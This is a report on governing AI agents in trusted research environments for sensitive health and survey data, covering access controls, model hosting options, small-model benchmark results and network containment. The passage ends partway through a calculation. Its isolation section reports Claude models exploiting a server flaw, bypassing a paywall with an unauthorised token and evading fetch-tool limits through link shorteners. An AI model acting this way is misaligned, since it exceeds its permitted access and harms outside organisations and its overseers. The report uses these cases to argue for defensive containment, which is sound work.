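# Governing AI agents inside trusted research environments

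## How a trusted research environment works

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a controlled computing system where approved people analyse sensitive data without taking the data out. Some organisations call theirs a secure data environment or a data enclave. Researchers use TREs to study records on health, education and social care. They usually log in through a web browser, work on a remote machine close to the data, and take away only tables, graphs and other results that a reviewer has approved.

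The United Kingdom has dozens of TREs. DARE UK, a national programme that works to strengthen and connect them, ran an open survey between April and September 2025. Its *UK Sensitive Data Research Infrastructure Landscape Review 2025* (2026) reports that 48 of the 63 organisations that answered (76%) identified themselves as TREs. The organisations surveyed support nearly 7,000 active projects a year, and the national total is probably higher because the survey counts only those that chose to reply. In the early results, published as *Understanding the TRE landscape* (2025), most environments supported up to 100 projects a year and a small group supported well over 250. Seventy per cent offered graphics processors or other computing suited to AI, up from under half in 2023. Researchers mostly want that hardware for training models on sensitive data, but it can also run a language model.

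### Why data holders stopped sending out copies

The older way to share research data was to send a copy. UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, did this from 2012. Approved researchers downloaded de-identified data to their own computers after signing an agreement that set the terms of use and required them to delete the files when the project ended, according to an Oversight Committee report (UK Biobank, 2026). After the download, the data holder has little to rely on except the signed agreement. In June 2026 the committee was still recommending audits to confirm that researchers on finished projects had deleted their files.

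Patient records can identify people even after names are removed. The developers of OpenSAFELY, a TRE for general practice records in England, therefore treat pseudonymised records (those without names, addresses or dates of birth) as potentially identifying. They point out that someone with a comprehensive set of NHS records could find a celebrity's entire history by searching for publicly known facts. The date and town of a footballer's broken leg might be enough. A contract can forbid that search, but the data holder can't see whether anyone ran it on a laptop elsewhere.

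The health service also lost research data over earlier plans to gather health records in a central database and distribute copies to many places. The plans caused such disquiet that 3 million people opted out of research use, according to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group that builds OpenSAFELY. People who opt out are unlikely to be a random sample, so each wave of objections makes the remaining records less representative of the population.

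Official policy in England now favours access over distribution. NHS England's *Accessing data for research and analysis* describes secure data environments as the default route to NHS data for research, a change that the Goldacre Review of health data use had recommended. NHS England also expects the change to give researchers quicker access and more consistent services. Its October 2023 policy paper committed to a phased move, so the two models have overlapped for years. DARE UK's *UK Sensitive Data Research Infrastructure* (2023) recorded the same shift away from distribution across the wider research system.

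Moving researchers onto a platform does not by itself keep the data there. UK Biobank opened a cloud platform in 2020 and made it the default in mid-2024, with controls meant to restrict downloads of participant-level data. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained anything else. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. Staff found three listings that appeared to offer participant-level data, one of which advertised records on all 500,000 volunteers. In two of the three cases, someone not registered on the project had got in through a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, though its account of the incident relies heavily on what the institutions involved told it.

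The response shows that the missing control was a check on what left the platform. In *A message to our participants*, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, first announced a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports. By June the Oversight Committee had gone further, keeping the platform shut until a person, or eventually a program, checked every output. A December 2026 event notice from the University of Manchester, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, describes a staged reopening on a new platform. In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) argue more broadly from the case that review before access has ethical and operational limits, and that oversight has to continue in proportion to risk for as long as the data are in use.

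### One project from application to publication

In a hypothetical study of 8,000 stroke patients, a university team wants to know whether patients who reached a specialist ward quickly were less likely to return to hospital within a year. A hospital holds the records in its TRE, which it built to the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE), a community-written specification that marks each requirement as mandatory, recommended or optional. DARE UK's *SATRE 2.0 is here* describes version 2.0, which added requirements for TREs that work together across organisations.

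The team starts with an application. Under SATRE, the operator must check that the project's legal, financial and ethical requirements are in place and assess the risks of processing the data. The data controller, the organisation legally responsible for a dataset, must agree before anyone gets access to it. Individual environments add their own conditions. Applicants to OpenSAFELY must show a likely public benefit and hold research ethics approval, and NHS England decides on each application.

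After the project is approved, the operator verifies each researcher's identity and makes sure they have completed the relevant training before admitting them. It keeps training records tied to their level of access. Operators differ in how much experience they require. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) lists relatively demanding requirements: knowledge of electronic health records, a track record of good research and strong programming skills. Each stroke researcher then receives an account that no one else may use and must provide a second proof of identity at login.

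The operator now creates a workspace, the part of the TRE assigned to this project, with its own data, tools and users. All the required parties must approve bringing data in (ingress), and SATRE recommends holding only the minimum needed for the analysis. For the stroke team, that might mean arrival times, treatments and readmissions, without the free-text notes. The researchers' own files, such as a list of diagnosis codes, also come in through a controlled route. SAFEHR's *Data science onboarding*, a guide for new users of one working environment, describes how a researcher makes a transfer request and receives a link to a temporary container for the upload.

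The team then cleans the records, fits models, finds mistakes and starts again, probably for months. Most scrutiny happens at the start and end of the project. SATRE recommends that the operator log which datasets people open and when, but it doesn't require anyone to review the analysis while it is under way.

When the team has a table it wants to publish, it sends the file to the airlock, the controlled point where files are checked before they enter or leave. SATRE requires a documented disclosure control process for every output, and only the owners of the information or their delegates have permission to take data out. An output checker looks for anything that could reveal information about an individual, such as a row that describes a single patient. Binary files and very large tables are hard for a person to check, so the operator needs a written policy for them, which can be to refuse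 to release them. At the end of the project, the operator archives the logs and either archives or deletes the data. SATRE requires a standard process for this, which must meet legal requirements and best practice in data security.

SATRE acknowledges that technical measures cannot block every route by which data might leave. It says operators should prevent unauthorised movement of data "to a reasonable extent", and mentions a user photographing the screen as something that is difficult to control. Where technical measures fall short, the environment relies on trust in the researcher.

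### The Five Safes

Operators commonly organise these controls with a framework called the Five Safes, which judges data access by five questions.

| Safe | Question | Controls that answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this a lawful, ethical and worthwhile use of the data? | Approval by the data controller, ethics review, evidence of public benefit |
| People | Will these researchers use the data properly? | Identity checks, training, signed terms, individual accounts |
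| Settings | Does the environment prevent unauthorised use? | Separate workspaces, blocked internet connections, access logs |
| Data | How easily could someone identify a person in the records? | Removal of identifiers, supply of only the fields the project needs |
| Outputs | Could the released results reveal anything about an individual? | Output checking at the airlock |

The Five Safes work together, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. General practice records are among the most revealing kinds of data, so OpenSAFELY scores poorly on safe data. Its designers compensate with an unusually strict setting and careful checks on outputs. A small survey with coarse age bands could reasonably have less strict controls.

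The five safes framework is easier to adopt than to satisfy. UK Biobank had aligned its access policies with all five safes well before the April 2026 incident, but its control on outputs relied on researchers keeping their promises. A control enforced only by contract is a weak point, and the other four controls did not compensate for it.

### The usual components

Microsoft publishes Azure TRE, a design for building trusted research environments on its cloud. Microsoft's *Terms and Definitions* distinguishes services shared by every workspace, such as a firewall, a package mirror and a source-code mirror, from services that belong to a single workspace, such as remote desktops and machine-learning tools.

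A researcher first connects to a remote desktop. Azure TRE provides this through Guacamole, a program that shows a Windows or Linux machine in a browser window, so the researcher can see the data while the files stay inside the environment. Imperial College London's *Trusted Research Environment*, a pilot limited so far to test and synthetic data, works the same way. Under SATRE, users may paste text in through the clipboard but may not copy data out.

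The workspace sits behind the desktop, and Microsoft treats it as the security boundary. Only authorised users can connect to it, it can connect outwards only to defined locations, and nothing should leave unless someone has explicitly configured the transfer. Any person or program inside the workspace can move data around it without restriction, which is convenient for a small team of vetted colleagues. In Microsoft's *Azure TRE Architecture*, each workspace has its own network, and traffic passes only if the firewall or gateway explicitly permits it.

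The records are often kept in a database. SATRE allows several projects to share one database server if the administrators keep the projects' users and data apart. The *Digital Research Policy* of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the United States, provides for a project workspace with copies of patient data, a shared drive for the team's other files, and a "scratchpad" area of a database for the project. Permissions to import and export files are separate.

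Modern analysis depends on public software libraries, which a machine without internet access cannot fetch. A package mirror keeps copies of them on an internal server. In the environment that SAFEHR describes, the usual command for installing Python packages works unchanged because the operator has pointed it at the mirror. R packages also come from a mirror, including ones that the researcher's machine must compile. The operator decides how strictly to filter the mirror. Under SATRE, a pre-approved set of packages and scans for malicious ones are both optional.

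A code repository stores the team's scripts with a history of every change. SATRE recommends such tools because they make an analysis easier to reproduce and audit. Microsoft's list of components includes the program Gitea both as a repository inside a workspace and as a shared mirror of outside source code. The last component is the airlock, where reviewers use separate virtual machines to inspect files entering and leaving the environment.

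These parts communicate over a network that is not completely isolated. SATRE requires operators to block outbound internet connections by default, but permits limited exceptions for some services, such as software that must contact a licensing server when it starts. It also prohibits connections between users in different projects, and restricts shared file stores and similar services to members of a single project. In Microsoft's design, however, all workspaces use the same package mirror. A workspace without internet access can therefore still reach several services inside the organisation's boundary, some of which also serve other projects.

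### Environments where researchers never see the records

In the stroke study, as in most TREs with remote desktops, researchers can open the table and scroll through the records of 8,000 patients. OpenSAFELY's designers chose not to allow this. Users write code that runs where the data is stored, and they see only summary results.

A researcher begins on an ordinary computer with dummy data, randomly generated records that have the same structure as the real ones. The researcher writes code in a purpose-built query language to select and shape the patient data, then uses Python, R or Stata to produce tables and graphs. Once the code works on the dummy data, the researcher submits it as a job, and OpenSAFELY runs it in a secure zone within the domain of the company that already stores the records. The researcher can then view log files and results in a tool called Airlock, which automatically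 restricts very large files and certain file types. At least two trained people check any result before the researcher can take it out. OpenSAFELY reports that most requests have cleared this stage in under seven days.

An analyst who cannot look at the data will be slower to notice a hospital that records blood pressure in the wrong column, and dummy records may not contain that kind of error. The Bennett Institute sees a scientific benefit in the restriction, because researchers have to decide in advance what they are testing and have less opportunity to adjust the analysis until they find a result. Nobody writes the code while looking at real patients' records, so it can also be public. A live dashboard shows each job and who requested it, and researchers must publish their code when they share results, so anyone can compare what a team did with what it had permission to do. A conventional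 TRE usually publishes only a list of approved projects.

Code submission remains the less common pattern in the standards. SATRE lists it as optional. *SAFE Setting Requirements*, from HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, requires providers to let people run analyses remotely with minimal hands-on access, but also to offer a secure environment where they can do the analysis directly. OpenSAFELY also depends on agreements with the companies that store the records. As of January 2026, research access to data held by Optum, one of its two main suppliers, was temporarily closed while Optum and NHS England settled the funding.

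### What changes when the user is an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot that suggests code for a person to run, an agent runs the code itself, reads any error message, edits the code and tries again. It may do this dozens of times before anyone checks its work. On the stroke study, it could query the database, install a statistics package, fit the models and prepare the airlock request.

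A researcher with the same access could do all of that too. But operators designed their controls for researchers, and some of what they could assume about people is not true of AI agents.

The most obvious difference between agents and human researchers is speed. Two people can check every output from OpenSAFELY because human teams produce results slowly enough for checkers to keep up. An agent could generate several hundred tables in an afternoon, and the operator would then have to let the queue grow or check each file more quickly. Staffing is already a constraint without agents. UK Biobank plans to automate its output checks because manual checks at its scale would require so many staff. Agents would also make logs harder to review. After the April incident, UK Biobank had to work through large audit logs going back to mid-2024, and those mostly recorded human activity.

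Persistence matters because many controls work by making misuse tedious. A researcher whose installation fails will probably email the support desk and move on to other work. An agent may keep trying, with another version, another server or another way of reaching the same file, even if nobody intends any harm. SATRE's "reasonable extent" is a sensible standard for people, who get tired and worry about their careers, but reasonable precautions may have to be much tighter for a program that can make a thousand attempts overnight.

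Accountability is harder to transfer to agents. The "people" part of the Five Safes relies on training, signed terms and the prospect of punishment. These have some force. UK Biobank, for example, banned the investigators and institutions behind the listings from using its data. An agent's instructions can include rules, but an agent cannot sign an agreement, and a ban would not deter it. A person or institution therefore has to be responsible for what the agent does, whether that is the researcher who set the task, the principal investigator or the operator who let the agent in. If a TRE does not settle which of them is responsible in advance, it will have to do so after an agent makes a mistake.

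The rule of one person per account becomes hard to apply when an agent works inside a researcher's session. According to SATRE, individual accounts make it possible to assign permissions and log what each person does. If the agent uses the researcher's login, the log attributes every action to the researcher, including those the researcher never saw. Two of the UK Biobank cases involved the same confusion between the account and the person using it. It was a breach in those cases, but with agents it could easily become normal practice. There is some precedent for giving an agent its own account, since SATRE already requires operators to authenticate services as well as users, and recommends common machine identities for groups of TREs that work together. But an agent decides what to do next as it works, unlike a backup service that repeats the same job every night.

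Suppose the stroke team brings in such an agent. Its workspace has no internet connection but can reach five internal services: the database with the 8,000 patients' records, a package mirror, a code repository, a shared file store, and a model server. The model server supplies the agent's reasoning by running an open-weight model, which is a language model whose parameters the hospital has downloaded and can run on its own machines. Only the stroke team uses the database, the repository and the file store, but the package mirror and the model server also take requests from every other project in the hospital's TRE.

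## Ways of bringing an AI agent to protected data

The stroke team's agent has two parts, which can run in different places. The language model reads and produces text. A program around it, often called a harness, sends the model its instructions, runs the code the model writes and returns the result in the next prompt. According to *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026), the model normally receives previews of the data, printed values, error messages and intermediate results this way. Even if a researcher's request contains no patient data, the model will therefore receive patient records when the agent prints the first rows of a table to see what the columns look like.

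Records will usually go to wherever the model runs, unless the system is designed to prevent it. An operator can choose among four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where prompts go | Who could read them, besides the project team | Main cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model in the workspace | They stay in the workspace | The TRE's administrators | The model must fit the workspace's hardware |
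| Model server shared by several workspaces | To another machine in the organisation | The server's administrators | Queues and request limits |
| Cloud model over a private connection | To a cloud provider | The provider's staff, in some circumstances | Strict privacy settings rule out some models |
| Agent outside the TRE | To an outside provider, without real records | The outside provider | The agent cannot inspect the data or its faults |

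### An open-weight model in the workspace

When the model, the harness and the data share a workspace, prompts and error messages pass between programs on the same machine, and the people who can read them could already read the data. But if the harness keeps a transcript of each session, a day's work on the stroke study would leave a file with fragments of many patients' records. The operator has to protect that file and delete it along with the data.

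Smith, Roff and Brown, in *Protecting confidential data when using AI coding assistants*, warn that programs for running AI models locally may still contact the internet for updates, downloads, usage reporting or web searches. They advise cutting the network connection instead of trusting the program's settings. A TRE workspace already blocks such connections, so it is well suited to running a local model, provided the operator allows the model in. UK LLC (2025), which runs a TRE for long-term population studies, does not allow this.

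The model also has to fit in the memory of the workspace's graphics processor. Rounding the model's parameters to fewer digits saves memory. Smith and colleagues report that moderate rounding usually costs little accuracy, while aggressive rounding noticeably degrades the results. Even with rounding, a single graphics processor can hold only a fairly small model, and until recently there was little evidence on whether models of that size could do useful work with research data.

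### What small models can do with survey data

*Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on data preparation, which means turning raw files into variables ready for analysis. The data came from Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had already written R scripts to clean the data, and a colleague had reviewed the code, so the team could compare the models' output with a human-made result.

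The team divided the work into 20 tasks that together required 102 variables. For each task, an agent received detailed instructions, the raw data files and a description of every variable and its codes. The agent wrote an R script, then ran and corrected it until it had a finished dataset. The agent could not see the human scripts or their results. Each model attempted each task three times. The team set the randomness of the models' output fairly high because, at lower settings, agents often stayed stuck on their first bug.

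A program then compared each agent's dataset with the human one, cell by cell. A categorical variable, such as ethnicity, passed if at least 95% of its cells matched. A continuous variable, such as body mass index (BMI), had to match almost exactly, with a normalised root mean squared error (the typical size of the differences, scaled to the variable) below 0.0001. The main measures build on those passes:

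- **Completeness** is the share of the 102 expected variables that a model produced.
- **Correctness** is the share of the produced variables that passed.
- **Balanced performance** is completeness multiplied by correctness, which gives the share of expected variables that a model both produced and got right.
- **Complete tasks** is the share of attempts in which every expected variable passed.

Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B produced 99.7% of the variables and got 86.2% of those right. Its balanced performance, the product of these two rates, was 85.9%.

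| Model | Parameters (billions) | Balanced performance | Complete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 85.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 24 | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | 73.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 62.1% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 14 | 52.6% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | No valid output | No valid output |

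Gemma 4 E4B failed because it could not reliably write its replies in the format the harness required, so its coding ability was never tested. The leading models need a graphics card with roughly 24 gigabytes of memory, which is expensive for a home computer but a modest expense for a hospital.

Gemma 4 31B completed whole tasks in 75% of attempts and got an average of 87.9% of the variables right within each task. In a guest blog for DARE UK, the researchers used the second figure as a completion rate, writing that the strongest models completed tasks "up to 87.9% of the time". The 75% figure is more useful to a researcher who needs every variable in a set.

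Most models did well on variables with widely shared definitions. All seven that produced valid output got language and region right on every attempt, but none ever completed housing tenure, whose categories are specific to the survey. Success was lower with longer prompts (a correlation of −0.75), largely because they contained more variable descriptions. Brief instructions also lowered the scores. Gemma's balanced performance fell to 61.4% when the team named only the variables and categories it wanted, without explaining how to derive them. The score of 85.9% therefore applies when a researcher has already worked out most of the logic and wants an agent to code it.

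These results make the arrangement look practical for routine coding, but a live TRE would be a harder setting. Next Steps is survey data that researchers can obtain under an ordinary End User Licence, and the agents worked in a closed local environment. The human-written scripts are also public, so some models may have been trained on them. Nixon and colleagues did not test security, so their scores do not measure whether an agent would open files outside its task, follow instructions hidden in the data or try to get around a restriction.

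### A plausible variable that is wrong

Nixon and colleagues ran six simple regressions to see whether mistakes in data preparation would change a study's findings. The regressions estimated how BMI and income differed by ethnicity, by sex and by whether a person was in paid work at 19. They ran each one on data prepared by humans, by Gemma 4 31B and by Ministral 3 14B, the weakest model with valid output. Gemma's data gave the same coefficients as the human data in all six.

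Ministral's data produced some badly wrong estimates for income. In the human data, people in paid work at age 19 had incomes at age 32 that were £38.60 lower than other people's (95% confidence interval £12.20 to £64.20 lower). In Ministral's data, their incomes were £10.60 higher, with an interval that included zero. The estimated income difference between White and Black African participants was £54 in the human data, with an interval that included zero, but £165 in Ministral's data, with an interval that excluded zero. A researcher using Ministral's data would have missed a real association between early paid work and later income, and reported an ethnic difference that the human data did not establish.

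This happened because Ministral had labelled some missing incomes "1" instead of "-1", so people for whom the question did not apply entered the analysis as if they had reported an income. The script ran without a warning and the variable looked normal. Missing-value codes accounted for many of the models' errors (Gemma's correctness rose to 94.4% when the team excluded missing values), and the income results show why reviewers should take these errors seriously.

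A commercial model made similar mistakes. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public, de-identified dataset on eye treatment and compared its work with a published analysis. When Claude had to write its own analysis plan, all six runs in its chat and coding modes left out the same 184 eyes, reducing the study group from 5,978 to 5,794. Its scripts had used a strict inequality at a cut-off, an error like writing "more than 70" instead of "at least 70". Comparing answers across runs would not have caught this error, because Claude made it every time.

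A detailed human-written plan fixed the size of the group in seven of the eight runs that finished. But Claude then repeatedly included the number of injections in the statistical model, although the plan excluded it and explained why. A reviewer who read only the plan would have missed the error.

Someone with statistical training therefore has to check the agent's code against the plan, particularly the rules for who is in the study and the model formula. For the stroke study, the reviewer should also count patients before and after each step, and tabulate every raw code against the new variable made from it. That table would have exposed Ministral's income error by showing missing answers in a real category. The team at University College London and Moorfields warns that line-by-line checking takes substantial time, which reduces the time an agent saves. Output checkers at the airlock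 can't replace this review, because they look for results that could identify someone, and a wrong coefficient usually doesn't.

### One model server for several workspaces

A shared server can run much larger models than a workspace with one graphics card. In June 2026, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) listed Kimi K2.6 among the models on its server. That model has a trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as Gemma 4 31B.

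Prompts now have to leave the workspace. In the stroke study, each one would carry whatever the agent had just read, including any error message, across the hospital's network to the model server. The server's administrators and anyone with access to its logs could read that traffic. NTNU tells its users that data does not leave its network and that the server does not store their requests. Aalto University's *Local LLM web APIs* similarly says that data never leaves the university's premises.

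A TRE needs a stricter assurance than either university gives, because it has to keep the stroke team's records from other projects in the same hospital, and a shared server could expose them. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines confidentiality failures in consumer software for running models, covering the machine's working memory, the files that surrounding programs save and the interface that answers requests. Text left behind in those places could come from another project if the server is shared, but not if it serves a single workspace.

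The operator also has to decide whether to log prompts. A log is the only way to reconstruct later what the model received, but it also gives the hospital a second collection of patient data, drawn from every project that uses the server. Each data controller would need to agree to its records being included.

Projects that use the larger model compete for computing time. NTNU allows ten simultaneous requests per access key, and Aalto warns users to expect some waiting. An agent can send requests all day without the pauses a person takes between questions, so a few busy projects could slow the server for everyone.

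### A cloud model over a private connection

A hospital can also send prompts to a commercial model through a connection that avoids the public internet. Mass General Brigham's *HOWTO* shows researchers how to call an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud from a secure workspace. A short script fetches an access key, sends two questions and prints the answers.

A private connection protects prompts on the way to the provider, but the provider's terms determine who can read them after that and how long they are kept. Microsoft says that prompts to the models it hosts, including OpenAI's, are not available to OpenAI or to other customers, and that nobody uses them to train models without the customer's permission. But its software scans prompts for signs of abuse, and authorised employees may read a sample of those it flags. Clinical notes that describe self-harm or violence could plausibly trigger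 such a scan. Customers can apply for an exemption that turns off storage and human review, and can confirm the change in their account settings. Some optional features store message history. Deployments that Microsoft labels "Global" may process prompts in any region where the model runs.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers choose whether it keeps their prompts and answers. AWS's *Data retention* explains that customers who choose no retention can use models such as Claude Opus 4.8, but not Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2. To use the Fable models, they must let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and allow its staff to review them, though AWS does not pass them to Anthropic, which makes the models. For OpenAI's commercial models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Customers can apply for exemptions in both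 cases. Without one, a hospital that insists on zero retention cannot use some of the strongest models on sale, and access to strong models is the main reason to use the cloud.

These terms can change quickly. When Claude Fable 5 became available in June 2026, AWS required customers to agree to share their data with the model's developer, a condition it has since dropped. Terms also differ between models on the same cloud. According to a reply on the Microsoft Learn forum that cites Microsoft's documentation, Anthropic runs the Claude models offered through Microsoft on infrastructure it manages itself. A data controller should therefore approve a specific model, retention setting and region rather than "the cloud" in general. An administrator should also lock the retention setting, which AWS allows.

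Even then, the hospital depends on the provider keeping its promises. The same problem arises when a TRE borrows part of a supercomputer, because the owner may have no legal right to look at the data but still be technically able to. The TRUSTEE project (DARE UK webinar slides, *Federated Infrastructure for digital pathology Reporting and Expert Data Annotation*) aims to prevent such access with confidential computing, a processor mode that stops even the machine's administrators from reading the data. If model providers offered the same protection, hospitals would need to rely less on their promises.

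### An agent that never sees the records

The remaining arrangement keeps the agent outside the TRE and gives it a substitute for the data. The agent writes code, a person brings the code into the TRE, and the code runs on the real records with no model involved. OpenSAFELY already works this way for human researchers, so an agent could write much of the code without changing how code reaches the records.

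The simplest substitute for the data is metadata, a description of the data. For the stroke study, it might list the tables, columns, data types and permitted codes. *A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows* (2026) describes a system that builds an empty database from an approved description. An outside model tries out operations on the empty database and corrects the ones that fail. The finished procedure, including its reports and exports, then runs on the real database without calling a model again. The researchers built their implementation for chess, and hospital records would be a harder test.

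Simulated records help an agent check whether a query's answer makes sense, whereas an empty database only lets it check that the query runs. Smith and colleagues recommend creating artificial data with the same structure as the real data, developing the code on it with an AI assistant, then moving the code to a secure machine with no AI. They admit that some features are hard to imitate, such as an excess of zeros or the correlations between variables. An agent working on simulated stroke patients might never encounter one whose recorded discharge comes before their admission, and so would not write code to handle such records.

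More realistic substitutes can reveal more about real people. A generator that learns from patient notes may reproduce parts of them. The webinar slides that include Doran's talk list this as a risk to measure before using synthetic text. Even a summary can identify someone, for example by giving the maximum age in a small town as 104. Smith and colleagues' software removes extreme values and sensitive variable names from its summaries, but they still advise people to check what remains before sharing it.

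Because no real records leave the environment, the team can use the most capable model available, whatever its data retention terms. But the model has much less to work with. Nixon and colleagues' scores don't apply to this arrangement, because their agents could run scripts on the real survey files and then correct the scripts.

*InData* (2025) instead proposes barring the model from writing code and letting it call only a fixed set of vetted tools that handle the data locally. This removes the danger of running unchecked code, but limits the analysis to what the tools can do. *InData* also found that models in November 2025 were poor at problems that needed many tool calls in sequence, though newer models may do better.

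### An error message that quotes a patient

Suppose the outside agent writes code that expects one row per stroke patient. The code works on the dummy data, but in the real data one patient has two rows because of a transfer between hospitals, so the code stops and prints the patient's number, admission date and diagnosis. Smith and colleagues give a similar example from fisheries research, in which an error message about a duplicate entry identifies a fishing vessel.

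The agent needs information about what went wrong, but pasting in the error message would send a patient's record to an outside company, which the arrangement exists to prevent. An automatic link that returned errors to the agent would also send the record, without anyone noticing.

OpenSAFELY has already faced this problem with human researchers. Every job produces a log, and the *Log File Security Policy* states that logs from real data may contain small amounts of patient-level information. Approved researchers read these logs inside the secure environment, including those of failed jobs (OpenSAFELY, *Viewing outputs with Airlock*). Since December 2025, they have seen only the last 10 kilobytes of each log (OpenSAFELY, *Truncated viewing of log files*, 2025). This reduces how much data a careless print command can expose. It does little for the stroke team, because a crashing program usually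 writes its error message at the end of the log, which is still visible.

Another option is to remove the patient's details automatically. Apache SeaTunnel, a data-processing project, advises users to redact record values from logs before giving the logs to an AI service. But a filter has to recognise every value that could identify someone, and an admission date looks much like any other date. Returning only a line number and an error type from a fixed list is safer. Even that can leak information if the agent writes the code, since a script could raise one error if a patient has diabetes and another if not. Anything returned to the agent therefore needs the same scrutiny as other results leaving the TRE.

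The most practical fix is for a researcher to read the error inside the TRE, add an invented patient with two rows to the dummy data, and tell the agent that the code must handle duplicates. The agent can then reproduce the fault and correct it without seeing the real record. However, someone who understands the error has to do this for every bug. Sending each log through output checking would be much slower, because each check can take several days and an agent that needed 20 corrections could spend months waiting.

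## Isolation from the internet and access to internal services

A hospital that lets an agent work on real records will probably start with network isolation, which blocks direct connections between the agent's workspace and the internet. Containment is a stronger condition, under which the agent cannot affect or inform anything outside its permitted scope, directly or through another service.

Containment can fail even when an agent is isolated from the internet. For example, the stroke team's agent might save a table of patients in a folder that the hospital's diabetes researchers can also open. No data would have reached the internet, but people without permission to see the stroke records could now read them.

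### What blocking the internet prevents

An agent without an internet connection cannot upload a file to a public website, paste a patient's history into an outside search engine or email the wrong person. It also cannot read a web page written to mislead it. A firewall rule that covers every program in the workspace, which operators that follow SATRE already have, prevents all of this without the operator having to predict what the agent might try or why.

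Recent experience at Anthropic supports isolating agents from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude did on real websites when it had live access. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

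In one of these cases, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, Claude requested a token without authorisation to query a dashboard of vote counts that normally requires a fee. The counts were aggregates, and Claude did not open or change any voter's registration record. An agent doing ordinary research, such as gathering background data for a health study, could easily come across a similar dashboard.

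The link-shortening cases show why the network itself should block internet access. The limits were in Claude's web-fetching tool, and Claude found a way to use the tool that those limits did not cover. A firewall stops the connection whichever tool the agent uses.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately enabled and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests.

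Neither report compares the same agents with and without an internet connection, so neither shows what those agents would have done with access only to internal services. The case for isolation doesn't depend on that comparison, because an agent that cannot reach a website cannot submit a form on it.

### Testing the block from inside

An operator may wrongly believe that it has blocked internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet.

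Anthropic's first scan for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access, which contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A hospital can also lose track of which tests have internet access, as Anthropic did.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation that is supposed to be offline.

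In a TRE, a short script could run this check in the workspace before each agent session. It would use the agent's own account and try to reach several outside addresses, and every attempt should fail. The script should also try to open other projects' folders and databases, since these can be accessible even when the internet is blocked.

Anthropic recommends telling the agent "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the firewall fails, the second wording becomes false, but the first still applies. In the incidents above, a false statement of that kind may have led Claude to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

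### The path through the package mirror

A firewall test covers only the workspace's own connections. To see how far an agent's actions could reach, an operator can draw the TRE as a graph, with a point for each service and an arrow for each permitted connection. Network isolation rules out a direct arrow from the workspace to the internet, but containment depends on every path that starts at the workspace, including indirect paths through other services.

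Suppose the hospital has set up the stroke team's five internal services like this:

| Service | Projects that use it | What the service itself connects to |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | All projects | Public package sites on the internet |
| Model server | All projects | The site from which the hospital downloads models |
| Database | Stroke study only | The hospital's main record system |
| Code repository | Stroke study only | A mirror of public source code |
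| File store | Stroke study only | The airlock |

The workspace has no arrow to the internet, but there is a path two arrows long:

workspace → package mirror → public package sites

Each connection has a good reason to exist. The stroke team needs statistics packages from the mirror, and the mirror has to get them from somewhere. An administrator who reviewed the two connections separately could reasonably approve both. The workspace's firewall log would also correctly show that the agent had never contacted the internet.

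Whether an agent could use the path depends on how the mirror works. Some mirrors fetch missing packages from the internet when a user requests them, so a request from the workspace causes activity outside it. Others hold a fixed collection and make no outside requests. Both kinds look the same to a researcher installing a package. The graph therefore shows the operator which connections to examine, but not whether an agent could exploit them.

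Connections between systems inside the hospital also matter. If the study database can write back to the main record system, a faulty script in a research project could alter the record that a doctor reads on the ward. Containment would have failed even though no information had left the hospital.

### Forty projects and one shared folder

Shared storage creates many more paths than an administrator is likely to notice. Suppose the hospital's TRE has 40 projects, and all of them can read and write in one common folder. Any project can leave a file there for any other. The number of pairs that can exchange information is

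40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780.

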